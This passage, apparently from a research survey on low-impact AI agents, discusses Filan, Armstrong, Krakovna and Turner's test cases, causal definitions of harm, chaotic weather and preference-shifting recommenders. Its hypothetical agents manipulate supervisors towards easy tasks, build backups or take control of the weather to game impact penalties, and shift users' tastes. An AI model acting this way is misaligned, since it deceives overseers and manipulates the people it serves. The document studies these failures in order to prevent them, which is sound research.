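Filan used two cases to test both sides of Turner's trade-off. In one, an agent's objective scores highest if tiny machines consume the world, but a tasty sandwich scores nearly as high. The agent can make the sandwich, build the machines, or talk people into building them. It should make the sandwich. If it persuades people to build the machines, Turner's comparison does not penalize it for what they build, whereas the inaction baseline penalizes it heavily because nobody would have built the machines without the agent. Filan thought every published method he knew of would lead the agent to make the sandwich.

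In the other case, a supervisor gives the agent one task a day. One evening, the agent predicts that tomorrow's task will be to start an ice age. It could wait, or manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. Filan first thought that every published method would fail this test in its default form. An agent that takes responsibility for what people do has a reason to steer the supervisor towards small tasks.

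In the comments, a reader asked whether a stepwise inaction baseline would pass. Filan initially said no, because an inactive agent would ignore the order to start an ice age, so an agent that carried it out would be far from its baseline. He later wrote that this was wrong, because stepwise methods often compare two worlds in which the agent does nothing after the present moment. The agent ignores tomorrow's order in both worlds, so neither contains an ice age, and the agent has no penalty to avoid by manipulating the supervisor tonight.

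This is part of a more general reply to Turner. A stepwise penalty with inaction rollouts counts people's predicted reactions before the agent acts. If the agent expects a panic at the lake, it loses 6 points for drawing the water, which gives it a reason to choose a less alarming method. Once it has drawn the water, the panic is part of the baseline, and locking the pumps would bring a new penalty, so the agent leaves the residents alone.

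The weakness of the stepwise reply is that the agent has a reason to choose an action that leaves people unable to react, since it loses less if they react less. In a single step, it could draw the water through a machine that also locks the residents' pumps. Critics worry that a capable agent would find much more drastic ways of limiting reactions in advance.

The supervisor case has a similar gap. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for completing any task, and the penalty is 100 for starting an ice age, 1 for setting the table, and 2 for manipulating the supervisor.

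- An agent that considers only tonight loses 2 points by manipulating the supervisor and nothing by waiting, so it waits.
- An agent that plans for tomorrow as well expects 0 points if it waits, because it will refuse the ice age. If it manipulates the supervisor, it expects 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 points.

Filan's correction is right about the penalty for a single evening. But an agent that adds up its rewards over several days still has a reason to manipulate, because it prefers a task with a penalty low enough for it to carry out. Designers could remove that reason by making the agent plan for one task at a time, but this would give up any benefit from planning ahead.

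Filan thought the right behaviour might depend on whether the designers trust the supervisor more than their own measure of impact. Suppose a company gives copies of an agent to many users, none of whom should be able to start an ice age. Some people would defend steering users away from such requests, but an agent that openly refuses also prevents the ice age, and the user still knows what happened and can object.

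### The backup agent

The reaction can also come from another machine. Armstrong noticed that two low-impact agents can have a large effect together while each calculates that it has almost none. Suppose agents X and Y must both keep a fire tank full during a dry week, which lowers the lake by 10 cm. Each will do the whole job if the other doesn't. X reasons that Y would have taken the water anyway, so X has no impact under the inaction baseline. Y reasons the same way about X. When the week is over and nobody needs the water, neither agent has a reason to return it.

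This can happen even if there is no second agent at the start. If an agent did nothing, its designers would probably conclude it was faulty and build another, so its inaction baseline may already include a replacement that does the same work. An agent could also build its own backup during one task and then calculate a low impact for the next. Designers could make the agent count the backup's later effects as its own, but it would then be minimizing impact across tasks, which again gives it a reason to influence what its supervisor asks for.

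Armstrong has suggested exploiting the same blind spot deliberately. In his example, a laser needs two coordinates to hit an approaching asteroid. Two agents each supply one coordinate, and each assumes that the other's message will be scrambled. Each agent therefore expects the laser to miss regardless of its own answer, so it sees no impact in giving the correct coordinate. Both do so, and the laser destroys the asteroid. This plan needs both agents, whereas either could fill the fire tank alone. Critics replied that an agent might suspect the trick and give the wrong coordinate.

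### Causes that fail the but-for test

X's reasoning relies on the but-for test, by which an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Philosophers have long known that the test fails when something else would have caused the outcome anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The heart attack killed him, even though he would have died without it.

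Philosophers usually call this preemption, because one cause acts before another can. In overdetermination, two sufficient causes operate together, as when two bullets hit someone at once. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination more broadly, as any case where something is a cause under a theory but fails the but-for test. By that definition, X's pumping is a case of overdetermination under any theory where it is a cause, even if Y never switches on its pump.

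Beckers and colleagues use a modified test that holds some actual facts fixed. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, so they keep that fact and remove the heart attack. Batman would then have lived, so the heart attack was a cause of his death. If X pumped out the full 10 cm while Y stood by, the same method keeps Y's pump idle and removes X's pumping. The lake would then be 10 cm higher, so X caused the fall.

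Beckers and colleagues then define harm by comparing the outcome with a default utility, the level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below that default and choosing the action over some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. The harm is strict if the alternative would also not have led to something even worse. X strictly harms the residents if they could reasonably expect a full lake. But the default can be contentious, as Beckers and colleagues acknowledge. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters expect one, but arguably not in much of Europe.

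Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a default action instead:

Harm = the expected value of max(U(default) − U(actual), 0)

U(actual) is the person's actual utility, and U(default) is what it would have been if the agent had taken the default action. The formula has the same form as the truncated difference in relative reachability, but it measures a person's losses instead of the agent's options.

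In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have done so. Bob's utility is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them. The total harm is zero, because Eve would have robbed him if Alice hadn't. To find the direct harm, Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's influence on Eve and assume that Eve still does nothing when Alice doesn't steal the clubs. Bob would then keep them, so the direct harm is 1. Similarly, X causes a total harm of zero and a direct harm of 10 cm of water.

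Direct harm seems the better guide for X, but it misses the loss to residents who cut their water use from 5 cm to 3 cm. The agent affected their use only through their own decision, so if the comparison ignores that influence, the direct harm is zero, while the total harm is 2 cm. A designer who always used total harm would count this loss but excuse X.

Richens and colleagues accept that a modeller has to choose the default action and the relevant causal paths for each question. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller get the result they want, and ask for a principled way to choose. But Beckers and colleagues' own test can lead to blaming the wrong person, as Richens and colleagues show with an officer who doesn't rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot the soldier if he doesn't.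 The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we assume that the first sharpshooter still wouldn't have fired during a rescue, the rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having caused the death even though he could not have prevented it.

### How much water each agent should return

The table shows how much each agent would return under four ways of calculating its share. The agents took 10 cm in total, and all four assume that they act at the same time without consulting each other.

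| Comparison | X pumped 10 cm and Y stood by | Each pumped 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Only this agent does nothing, and the other reacts | X 0, Y 0 | X 0, Y 0 |
| This agent does nothing, and the other's pumping stays fixed | X 10, Y 0 | X 5, Y 5 |
| Neither agent works | X 10, Y 10 | X 10, Y 10 |
| Shapley value | X 5, Y 5 | X 5, Y 5 |

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result among its participants. Each participant's share is the average of what they add across every order in which the participants could join. Whichever agent joins first lowers the lake by 10 cm and the second adds nothing, so each agent's share is 5 cm. Triantafyllou and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the effect that runs through several agents, because the shares always add up to the whole effect. Turner had guessed that a solution to clinginess, if one exists, might use something similar.

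Holding the other agent's pumping fixed works best here for deciding how much water each agent should return. Whoever took the water puts it back, and the lake recovers exactly 10 cm. The Shapley value also gives the right total, but if X did all the pumping, Y has to return water it never took. If each agent compares the lake with a world where neither agent works, together they return 20 cm, twice what they took. That comparison is more useful before the agents start, when designers can use it to work out how much the pair will change the lake.

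Researchers who study failures in groups of language-model agents have met the same difficulty. *DCFA* (2026) describes attributing a failure as finding the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. This but-for test finds nothing if a backup agent would have made the same mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes an early benchmark for assuming that each failure has a single decisive step, and instead collects several experts' own judgements and reasons. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) had already listed identifying the agent responsible for a side effect as an open problem.

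Better records would help when the log is incomplete or the decisive step is hard to find. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions together cause harm and no step is decisive. Responsibility then lies only with the agents as a group. If two such agents have drained a lake and each is told to undo its own impact, they may return no water or too much, so their operators would do better to assign one of them to refill it.

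## The bucket of water and the weather: when a change counts as undone

An agent told to put something back has to know how close to the original is close enough. A neighbour who lends a cup of sugar will accept different sugar in return, but would not accept a different cat in place of their own. None of the three baselines specifies when a substitute is acceptable.

### A bucket beside a pool

Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, describes a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands in front of the pool, and the fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket in on the way. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. Afterwards, the robot could refill the bucket from the pool and put it back.

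Whether that undoes the change depends on what people cared about. Armstrong gives three versions of the bucket. If it held ordinary water and people just wanted a bucketful, the robot can restore it in seconds. If somebody had carefully balanced the water for an industrial process, restoring the exact balance of salts takes a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath that somebody's husband took before he died, and those particular molecules mattered, the robot can never restore them.

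Armstrong rejects a rule of always walking around the bucket, because almost any action does irreparable damage to some conceivable goal, and an agent that avoided all such damage would do nothing. The robot has to be able to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the water and getting across quickly is valuable. Both conditions are human judgements, so he concludes that any measure of low impact needs some information about human preferences.

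### Krakovna's and Turner's replies

Krakovna replied that the weight on the penalty can represent how much the goal matters compared with the bucket. If the robot has to put out a fire on the far side of the pool, the designer can set a low weight so that the robot runs straight through.

Suppose that kicking the bucket of water saves time worth 5 points on an ordinary errand and 500 points in a fire.

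| | Ordinary water | Industrial water | The husband's bathwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to people if it spills | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Right choice on an errand | kick | go around | go around |
| Right choice in a fire | kick | kick | kick |

A penalty that ignores preferences is the same for all three buckets. If the penalty is below 500 points, the robot makes the right choice in the fire. On the errand, the robot kicks all three buckets if the penalty is below 5 and none of them if it is above 5, so no single penalty is right for all three. Krakovna's reply therefore accounts for the value of the goal, but not for the differences between the buckets.

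With a penalty between 5 and 500, the robot's only mistake is to walk around ordinary water, which wastes 5 points. Turner replied that he expected a reasonably far-sighted agent with an attainable utility penalty to go around the bucket, because kicking it would change the agent's ability to achieve most of its auxiliary goals. He saw no real risk in leaving the bucket alone. He also thought that Armstrong had misunderstood the penalty, which is meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people, regardless of what happens to the molecules.

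This is a reasonable defence of attainable utility as a protection against catastrophe, but it doesn't help an agent decide whether a refilled bucket is good enough. Armstrong answered that avoiding the bucket is harmless here, but in other cases the agent will have to do the equivalent of kicking it. Krakovna added that a measure with no information about preferences could give the same penalty for a precious bucket and a worthless one.

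Another participant, Michael Cohen, argued that attainable utility might distinguish the buckets without information about what people want. Spilling the water makes each goal that uses it harder to achieve, by roughly the effort of replacing the water. Suppose that 20 of 100 auxiliary goals use the water. If having to replace it lowers the score on each of those goals by 1 point, the average loss across all 100 is 0.2 points. If having to replace a special mixture lowers each score by 50 points, the average loss is 10. The penalty is also smaller for a mixture that fewer goals can use. Cohen was unsure whether attainable utility works this neatly.

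If it does, it answers Armstrong about the industrial water but not about the bathwater. Most goals can use any water in place of the bathwater, so the average loss is 0.2, the same as for the ordinary bucket. A random goal might depend on the exact molecules in the bathwater, but it would be just as likely to depend on those in a bucket nobody wants.

Krakovna's other suggestion does cover the bathwater. The designer can give each goal or state x its own weight wₓ in the deviation measure:

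d(s; b) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Here f is either the truncated or the absolute difference. A large weight on keeping this particular water makes the robot go around it. Armstrong's point is that choosing that weight requires knowing something about the owner. Krakovna accepted this, provided the measure needs less information than learning human values in general. She thought an agent could infer some of the weights from the starting state, since people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. A bucket of old bathwater on a shelf suggests somebody is keeping it, although they may have forgotten to empty it.

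Armstrong said that he and Krakovna were then in full agreement. He thought low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small change. *Low impact agency* adds that two people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large event. It suggests a cautious rule for disagreements:

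d(A, B) = max(d(A), d(B))

An action then has a high impact if either person thinks so, so the widow's view of the bucket prevails over the pool attendant's. This rule is less restrictive than protecting every conceivable goal, because only the views of people who exist count. But if everyone on Earth counted, somebody would probably object to almost any action.

### Why the weather can't be put back

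The robot can refill the bucket, but no agent can return the atmosphere to the exact state it would otherwise have been in. Weather is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones. Palmer (2024) describes the butterfly effect, in which a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil can set off a tornado in Texas a week later. If a difference of a millionth of a degree doubled every day, it would reach about one degree after 20 days.

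A robot causes differences of this kind whenever it moves or warms the air. To cancel them, it would have to know exactly how the surrounding air was moving, and its corrections would disturb the air again. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that everything an agent does or doesn't do has some physical impact, so they wanted an agent with no important impact. They thought chaotic effects on the weather should count as low impact even when they lead to an importantly different world.

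The agent should leave such changes alone. Although it caused them, the new weather is, on average, no better or worse than the weather it replaced. A penalty on the distance from the no-action world doesn't account for this, and it can fail in two ways.

### An ice age to cool a data centre

*Test cases for impact regularisation methods* (Filan, 2019) describes an agent whose task is to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or start an ice age, which cools the building more efficiently. Normal cooling and the ice age both eventually move nearly every molecule in the atmosphere by about the same amount. The agent should cool the building normally.

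Suppose that either action produces a deviation of 1,000, and that normal cooling earns 50 points and the ice age 60. With a penalty weight of β, the agent's options are worth:

- 0 for doing nothing
- 50 − 1,000β for normal cooling
- 60 − 1,000β for the ice age

The agent does nothing if β is above 0.06 and starts an ice age if β is below 0.06. Normal cooling is never the best option, because the penalty is the same for a small harm and an enormous one.

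Lindner and colleagues describe this as a general problem in chaotic environments, where the agent either refuses to act or acts with too little restraint. The stepwise baseline doesn't prevent it, because even a single action leads to different weather than a single no-op. They note that the problem is most serious when the environment is sensitive to actions the agent needs for many tasks, such as moving. If only an unusual action such as firing a weapon has chaotic effects, a penalty that prevents it does little harm to the agent's normal work.

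As with Yudkowsky's cauldron robot, the problem gets worse as agents learn more physics. Tests on a simple agent that doesn't model a fan's effect on a storm would not reveal the problem. Lindner and colleagues advise against limiting an agent's ability to predict, because it needs that ability to avoid side effects.

### Taking control of the weather

The agent may instead try to make the atmosphere less sensitive to its actions. Suppose it has ten tasks, and the baseline restarts before each one. Each task disturbs the weather and adds a deviation of 1,000, for a total of 10,000.

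During the first task, the agent could also build machines that control the weather. This barely increases the deviation, because the air would have ended up in a different state anyway. From the second task on, the machines keep the weather to a fixed schedule whether or not the agent acts. Its later actions therefore cause no deviation in the weather, and the total falls to 1,000.

The agent has taken over a natural process that affects everyone to make its own work count as low impact, which is a severe form of interference. This requires an agent that plans across tasks, unless the baseline is stepwise. A stepwise baseline restarts at every step, so one long task can be enough.

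Exempting the weather from the penalty would not be safe either, because a capable agent might find a small disturbance that leads to a particular disaster. In computer simulations, scientists have found small changes to the conditions around Hurricane Fiona that give it a track like Hurricane Sandy's and an even lower central pressure. The model they used to search for those changes was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, so it isn't clear that the same changes would work in the real atmosphere. An agent could steer hurricanes towards land with the same kind of methods that some researchers hope will keep them away.

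### Coarser descriptions

A common remedy is to ignore the molecules and describe the world by features that people might notice. In the data-centre case, Filan suggests average conditions over a region. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for every degree the average temperature changes. If normal cooling changes it by 0.001 degrees, the agent gets 49.99 points. If the ice age lowers it by 5 degrees, the agent gets 10 points. The agent therefore cools the building normally.

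Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a much longer list, of perhaps twenty billion features. *Low impact agency* gives the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples. If φᵢ is the value of the i-th feature, one way to measure the deviation is:

d(s; b) = the expected value of maxᵢ |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b)|

This counts only the feature that has changed most, so small differences across billions of features don't add up to a large penalty. The drawback is that once one feature has changed by 10 units, the agent can change all the others by up to 10 units without increasing the penalty.

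Taylor et al. (2016) considered using a few key features, which people could choose or the system could derive from its own model of the world. The pink car problem remains, because an agent that builds someone a house could lower its penalty by keeping them out of it.

Choosing the features is also difficult. In Filan's second data-centre case, normal cooling changes where hurricanes strike, but they happen to hit empty land. The agent could instead direct them at industrial countries, destroying the factories whose emissions make the data centre harder to cool. The total number of hurricanes stays about the same, so a description that includes only the total doesn't distinguish the two plans. If the description also includes where each hurricane lands, the agent is penalized for normal cooling too, since that also moves hurricanes.

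Lindner and colleagues describe this as a general limitation. Coarser features don't make the atmosphere less chaotic, and a small disturbance can still change something as coarse as next month's weather. They also warn that an advanced system may do better if it can change its own features, in which case the designer no longer controls how detailed they are.

A designer also can't just focus on large objects. *Low impact agency* repeats an argument of Armstrong's in which an agent realizes that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison, measured by the mass displaced.

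Even a familiar quantity can be the wrong one to penalize. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the agent is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one process makes 10 tonnes of poison and another makes 30 tonnes of oxygen, the agent chooses the poison. A larger penalty can shut the plant down but can't make the agent prefer the oxygen.

In the discussion of Armstrong's bucket, Donald Hobson suggested choosing features by how well they help predict the future. The average speed of shaken sand is a good feature by this standard, and the exact position of one grain is a poor one. Two buckets that look alike count as different if one is going into a swimming pool and the other into a nuclear reactor that will explode if the salts are wrong. The robot may tip out the first bucket but not the second. This works without information about preferences because the explosion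 is a large physical event. But Armstrong pointed out that human ideas of "similar enough" don't follow physical ones. If people just need some liquid, they may accept purple alcohol instead of the water, but if they want the husband's bathwater, they won't accept a substitute.

### Comparing forecasts

Hobson would also let the robot ignore its effects on hurricanes as long as it can't predict them, because it is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one. But if the robot works out how to cause a hurricane by twitching its elbow in a particular way, it must not do so.

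Lindner and colleagues suggest a similar approach, based on an argument by Armstrong and Levinstein. The agent compares the probabilities of events, averaged over all outside disturbances, rather than comparing one course of events with another. Suppose a city has a 2 percent chance of being hit by a hurricane this year. If the agent cools the data centre normally, the chance is still 2 percent, so there is no deviation, even if a hurricane later hits the city because of the cooling. If the agent steers a hurricane there, the chance rises to nearly 100 percent. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that used this idea.

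This seems the most promising of the remedies here for weather, but it would be wrong for the earlier case of the person who knocks over a vase on 10 percent of visits. In that case, the agent needs to know what would have happened on that particular visit. A designer would have to decide which sources of chance to average over.

Uncertainty can also hide harm. Suppose an agent releases a poison that will kill 100 people in a city of a million, and it can't predict which ones. Each person's risk of death rises by 0.01 percentage points. A penalty based on the largest change in any feature would be tiny, but a penalty that adds up the changes in risk would count 100 expected deaths.

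The agent may also benefit from staying ignorant, since a large effect can go unnoticed when the forecast is vague. *Low impact agency* warns that an agent has an incentive to change its model of the world until it believes its impact is low.

In the 2021 AXRP interview, Filan asked Krakovna whether a measure could distinguish a butterfly's effect on the weather from a deliberate hurricane without relying on human preferences. She thought a useful measure of that kind was probably impossible. We can use forecasts to show that the hurricane was predictable, but somebody still has to decide that a hurricane hitting a city matters more than one over the ocean. Even if impact has to include human preferences, Krakovna thought keeping it as a separate part of the reward might make the reward easier for people to interpret.

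### The harm done by putting things back

Restoring an earlier state may hurt people, even when an agent can restore it closely enough. *Low impact agency* raises this objection to the inaction baseline. An agent may have made a large change before its designers added the penalty, or because the reward outweighed the penalty at the time. The baseline then gives it a reason to reverse that change as far as it can, regardless of the harm. The danger grows with time, as people make decisions that depend on the change.

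Suppose an agent diverted a river twenty years ago, and 40 families have since built houses on the dry riverbed. An absolute deviation measure that covers the river and the houses would count both changes as deviations, because neither would have happened without the agent. If the agent sends the river back and floods the houses, both deviations shrink, so destroying the houses lowers the penalty. A truncated measure might ignore the houses because they are a gain, but then it wouldn't penalize the agent for flooding them.

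The review's alternative is the future inaction baseline, which judges impact only from the present onwards. This is the stepwise inaction baseline with an inaction rollout. Both predictions, one with the agent's next action and one without it, start with the houses standing. Flooding them therefore counts as a new deviation, so the agent leaves the river where it is.

The future inaction baseline still has the weaknesses described earlier for cars on bends, delayed effects and repairs. If the diversion dried up a village's wells and nobody has built on the riverbed, the agent should probably return the river to its old course, but this baseline penalizes it for that.

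*Low impact agency* allows an agent to reverse recent changes, such as an open door, more readily than old ones. Age is a sensible first guide, but what matters is whether anyone has come to rely on the change. A family might lay foundations on the old riverbed within a week of the river moving, or the bed might lie empty for twenty years. Before moving the river back, the agent should find out who lives there and ask them.

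## Recommender systems and users whose tastes change

A recommender system, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show someone, can change what its users want. Asking them whether to undo a change is therefore less helpful than asking families who live on a dry riverbed whether an agent should move the river back. A user who has come to like conspiracy videos will probably say she is happy with her feed. Her tastes would also have changed without the system, because people get bored, grow older and talk to friends.

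In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues treated unwanted changes in taste as side effects and designed a penalty for them. They focused mainly on recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so such a system can increase engagement by shifting users towards those tastes.

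### Predicting where a feed will lead

A platform can't observe tastes directly. It has a record of the slates it showed (lists of items) and what the user picked from each. Carroll and colleagues represented tastes and items as directions on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the two, so an item scores 1 if it matches the user's taste exactly and −1 if it points the opposite way. They also assumed a rule for how people choose:

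P(the user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) · exp(β · x·u)

Here u is the user's current taste, x·u is her engagement with item x, and β is how reliably she picks what she likes.

They then trained a neural network on past slates and picks. The network estimates a user's next taste from her history, and the choice rule uses that estimate to predict her next pick. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the real picks. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had it produce a slate, then sampled a simulated pick, added both to the history and repeated the process.

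The first version of the model predicts how a user's tastes will change from now on. The second estimates her original tastes from her later picks, then simulates her whole history with a different recommender to predict what her tastes would be now.

### The reference and the penalty

The researchers compared the shift under a proposed recommender with two references. One is the user's initial taste, held constant. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning the path her taste would take if the feed showed random items. These are close relatives of the starting-state and inaction baselines, with a random feed in place of the no-op. The measure of deviation is:

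D = the expected value of Σₜ (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ)

where xₜ is the item she picks at step t, uₜ is her taste at that step, and vₜ is the reference taste.

Suppose a user's taste starts at 130°, the recommender moves it to 270°, and a random feed would have moved it to 80°, her natural taste. She now picks an item at 270°, which scores 1 for engagement. The same item scores −0.77 for her initial taste and −0.98 for her natural taste, so this step adds 1.77 to the deviation measured against her initial taste and 1.98 to the deviation measured against her natural taste.

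The training objective is engagement minus a weighted amount of each deviation. If both weights are one third, the terms rearrange, apart from a constant factor, to:

xₜ·uₜ + xₜ·u₀ + xₜ·uₜʳ

where u₀ is the initial taste and uₜʳ is the taste under the random feed. The recommender therefore earns as much for pleasing the person the user was, or would have become, as for pleasing the person she is. The pick in the example earns 1 − 0.77 − 0.98 = −0.75.

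### What happened to the simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes started around 130°. These users drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. They also chose more predictably near 80° and especially near 270°, which raised engagement there. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated users, for recommenders trained on the true user dynamics. A short-term recommender optimizes only the next pick.

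| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender with no penalty got the most engagement by concentrating users' tastes in one region, far from where they began. The short-term recommender did the same to a lesser degree, so shortening a system's planning horizon doesn't stop it from shifting tastes. The penalty kept users closer to both references but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30 percent.

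A real platform would have to rely on the learned user model. When the researchers trained the long-term recommender on that model, its true sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model overestimated the unpenalized recommender's sum as 7.17, but it ranked the two recommenders correctly.

This is good evidence that designers can train a recommender on such an objective, but weak evidence that its users are better off. The sum in the last column is the objective itself, so a recommender trained on it should score well. The researchers also chose a setting that rewards manipulation. In half of the histories the model learned from, the feed was random 80 percent of the time, so the model had many examples close to the natural shift, but a commercial platform may have few.

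### Holding a taste still, and pushing it back

In the table's last row, the items suited users' initial tastes better than their current ones. Carroll and colleagues warn that a recommender that optimized only for initial tastes would take steps to keep people the same. Such a recommender would show clinginess by resisting users' own changes of mind.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how badly this can go. An AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest by chance, the system makes him a conspiracy theorist again.

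A system that maximizes a user's initial preferences can even change the taste it is supposed to respect. Derek, for example, dreams of being a poet but would hate the life if he tried it. The system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he is now miserable.

Comparing a user's tastes instead with how they would have shifted naturally avoids blocking ordinary change, but it gives the recommender a reason to offset its own influence. Suppose a user's interest in political videos starts at 50 on a scale of 100. An election would have raised it to 55, but the recommender has pushed it to 70. As in the lake example, returning it to 50 would undo both changes, while returning it to 55 would remove only the 15 points the recommender added.

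The attribution is right in the second case, but the recommender can remove those points only by influencing her again. It would have to hold back videos she now wants and show her others until she loses interest. That would be a second manipulation, even if it returned the number to exactly where it would have been, and she hasn't agreed to either one. She may also have come to value what she learned, or joined a campaign because of it.

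The 2022 penalty doesn't rule this out. In training, it uses the version of the user model that goes back to the beginning of the user's history, so if an earlier recommender has already moved someone to 270°, a new one can raise its score by moving her back towards 80° or 130°.

The designer can avoid the push without such a correction. Before showing her anything, the designer compares a feed that would take her interest to 55 with one that would take it to 70, and chooses the first. If the shift has already happened, the forecast should start from her present tastes, as the future inaction baseline does for the houses on the riverbed. The recommender can then stop pushing, tell her what it did, and offer to reset the feed.

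### Taking away the reward for influence

Another approach is to make influence worthless to the agent. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A user's preferences are their main example. They score each action in three steps:

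1. Simulate how the delicate variable would develop under a default action or policy.
2. Simulate the action under consideration, but substitute the default values for the delicate variable wherever it affects the outcome.
3. Give the agent the reward from this altered simulation.

The path-specific objective counts only the effects that reach the reward by paths that don't run through the delicate variable, here the user's taste. If a recommender makes a user fonder of politics, the simulation still generates her clicks from her default taste, so the recommender gets no reward for changing her taste or for changing it back. Under the 2022 penalty, by contrast, the real user still picks the items, which are then scored using the reference tastes, so the recommender can gain by steering her.

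In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed takes the long path, because in the simulation the person is still in the way after a push.

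The agent does respond to changes that have already happened. If it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path. This behavior suits a recommender, which should serve users' current tastes, but an agent should pull a person out of a river. The objective removes the agent's reason to repair a change as well as its reason to cause one, so designers have to consider both effects when they decide which variables are delicate.

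Farquhar and colleagues also tested a simulated recommender with ten user types and ten article types, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. They tried three ways of setting the default preferences: simulating a random recommender, using a simple rule for how tastes drift, and freezing tastes at their initial values. All three reduced the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and the random recommender worked slightly better than the other two.

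But preferences still drifted, even under a completely random policy, because users came to like what they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens if somebody presses the right spots but stays shut if they just fumble with it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already hear arguments from many directions.

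### What a random feed can stand for

A random feed doesn't respond to the user, so comparing a recommender with one isolates the part of a shift in her tastes that comes from choosing items for her. Carroll and colleagues' ideal reference was a user who could see and absorb everything available and then decide for herself. They used random slates of items as a practical approximation.

A random feed is a poor stand-in for having no feed at all. If 60 percent of a platform's videos are about dieting, about 60 percent of a random feed will be too, and a recommender that pushes users as far towards dieting as that feed does gets no penalty. In the 2022 simulation, the content was spread evenly around the circle, but the random feed still drew users from 130° towards 80°. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, whereas a real person might close the app.

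A perfect forecast of life without the system would still not settle how to judge a change. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider scoring actions by the preferences a person would have had if the system had done nothing:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here θ is the person's state of mind, and R_θ is how somebody in that state rates what the system does at step t. Judging the system by people's natural preferences allows for ordinary change but means no longer trying to help people improve on it. It also gives the wrong result for Derek. If nobody encourages him, he keeps dreaming of poetry, so by his natural preferences the system should push him into poetry.

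Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious. The most cautious one allows a policy only if every version of the person, influenced or not, rates it at least as highly as inaction. For Bob, only inaction meets this requirement. The requirement would also rule out a therapist's chatbot whose patient resents the treatment now but would be grateful later. They point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems sinister or welcome, depending on the story attached to it.

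### Measured shifts among people who use chat assistants

All the recommender results come from simulated users. Since 2025, researchers have measured how conversations with AI systems change real people, using comparison groups to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually long trial run with OpenAI. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human. The analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled.

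| Conversation topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Personal conversations raised the share choosing AI by 12.8 percentage points and lowered the share choosing a human by 8.8, relative to the change in the non-personal group. Both effects were statistically significant after adjustment for starting preferences. People who chose their own topics also moved towards AI, but their move away from humans was not clearly different from the non-personal group's.

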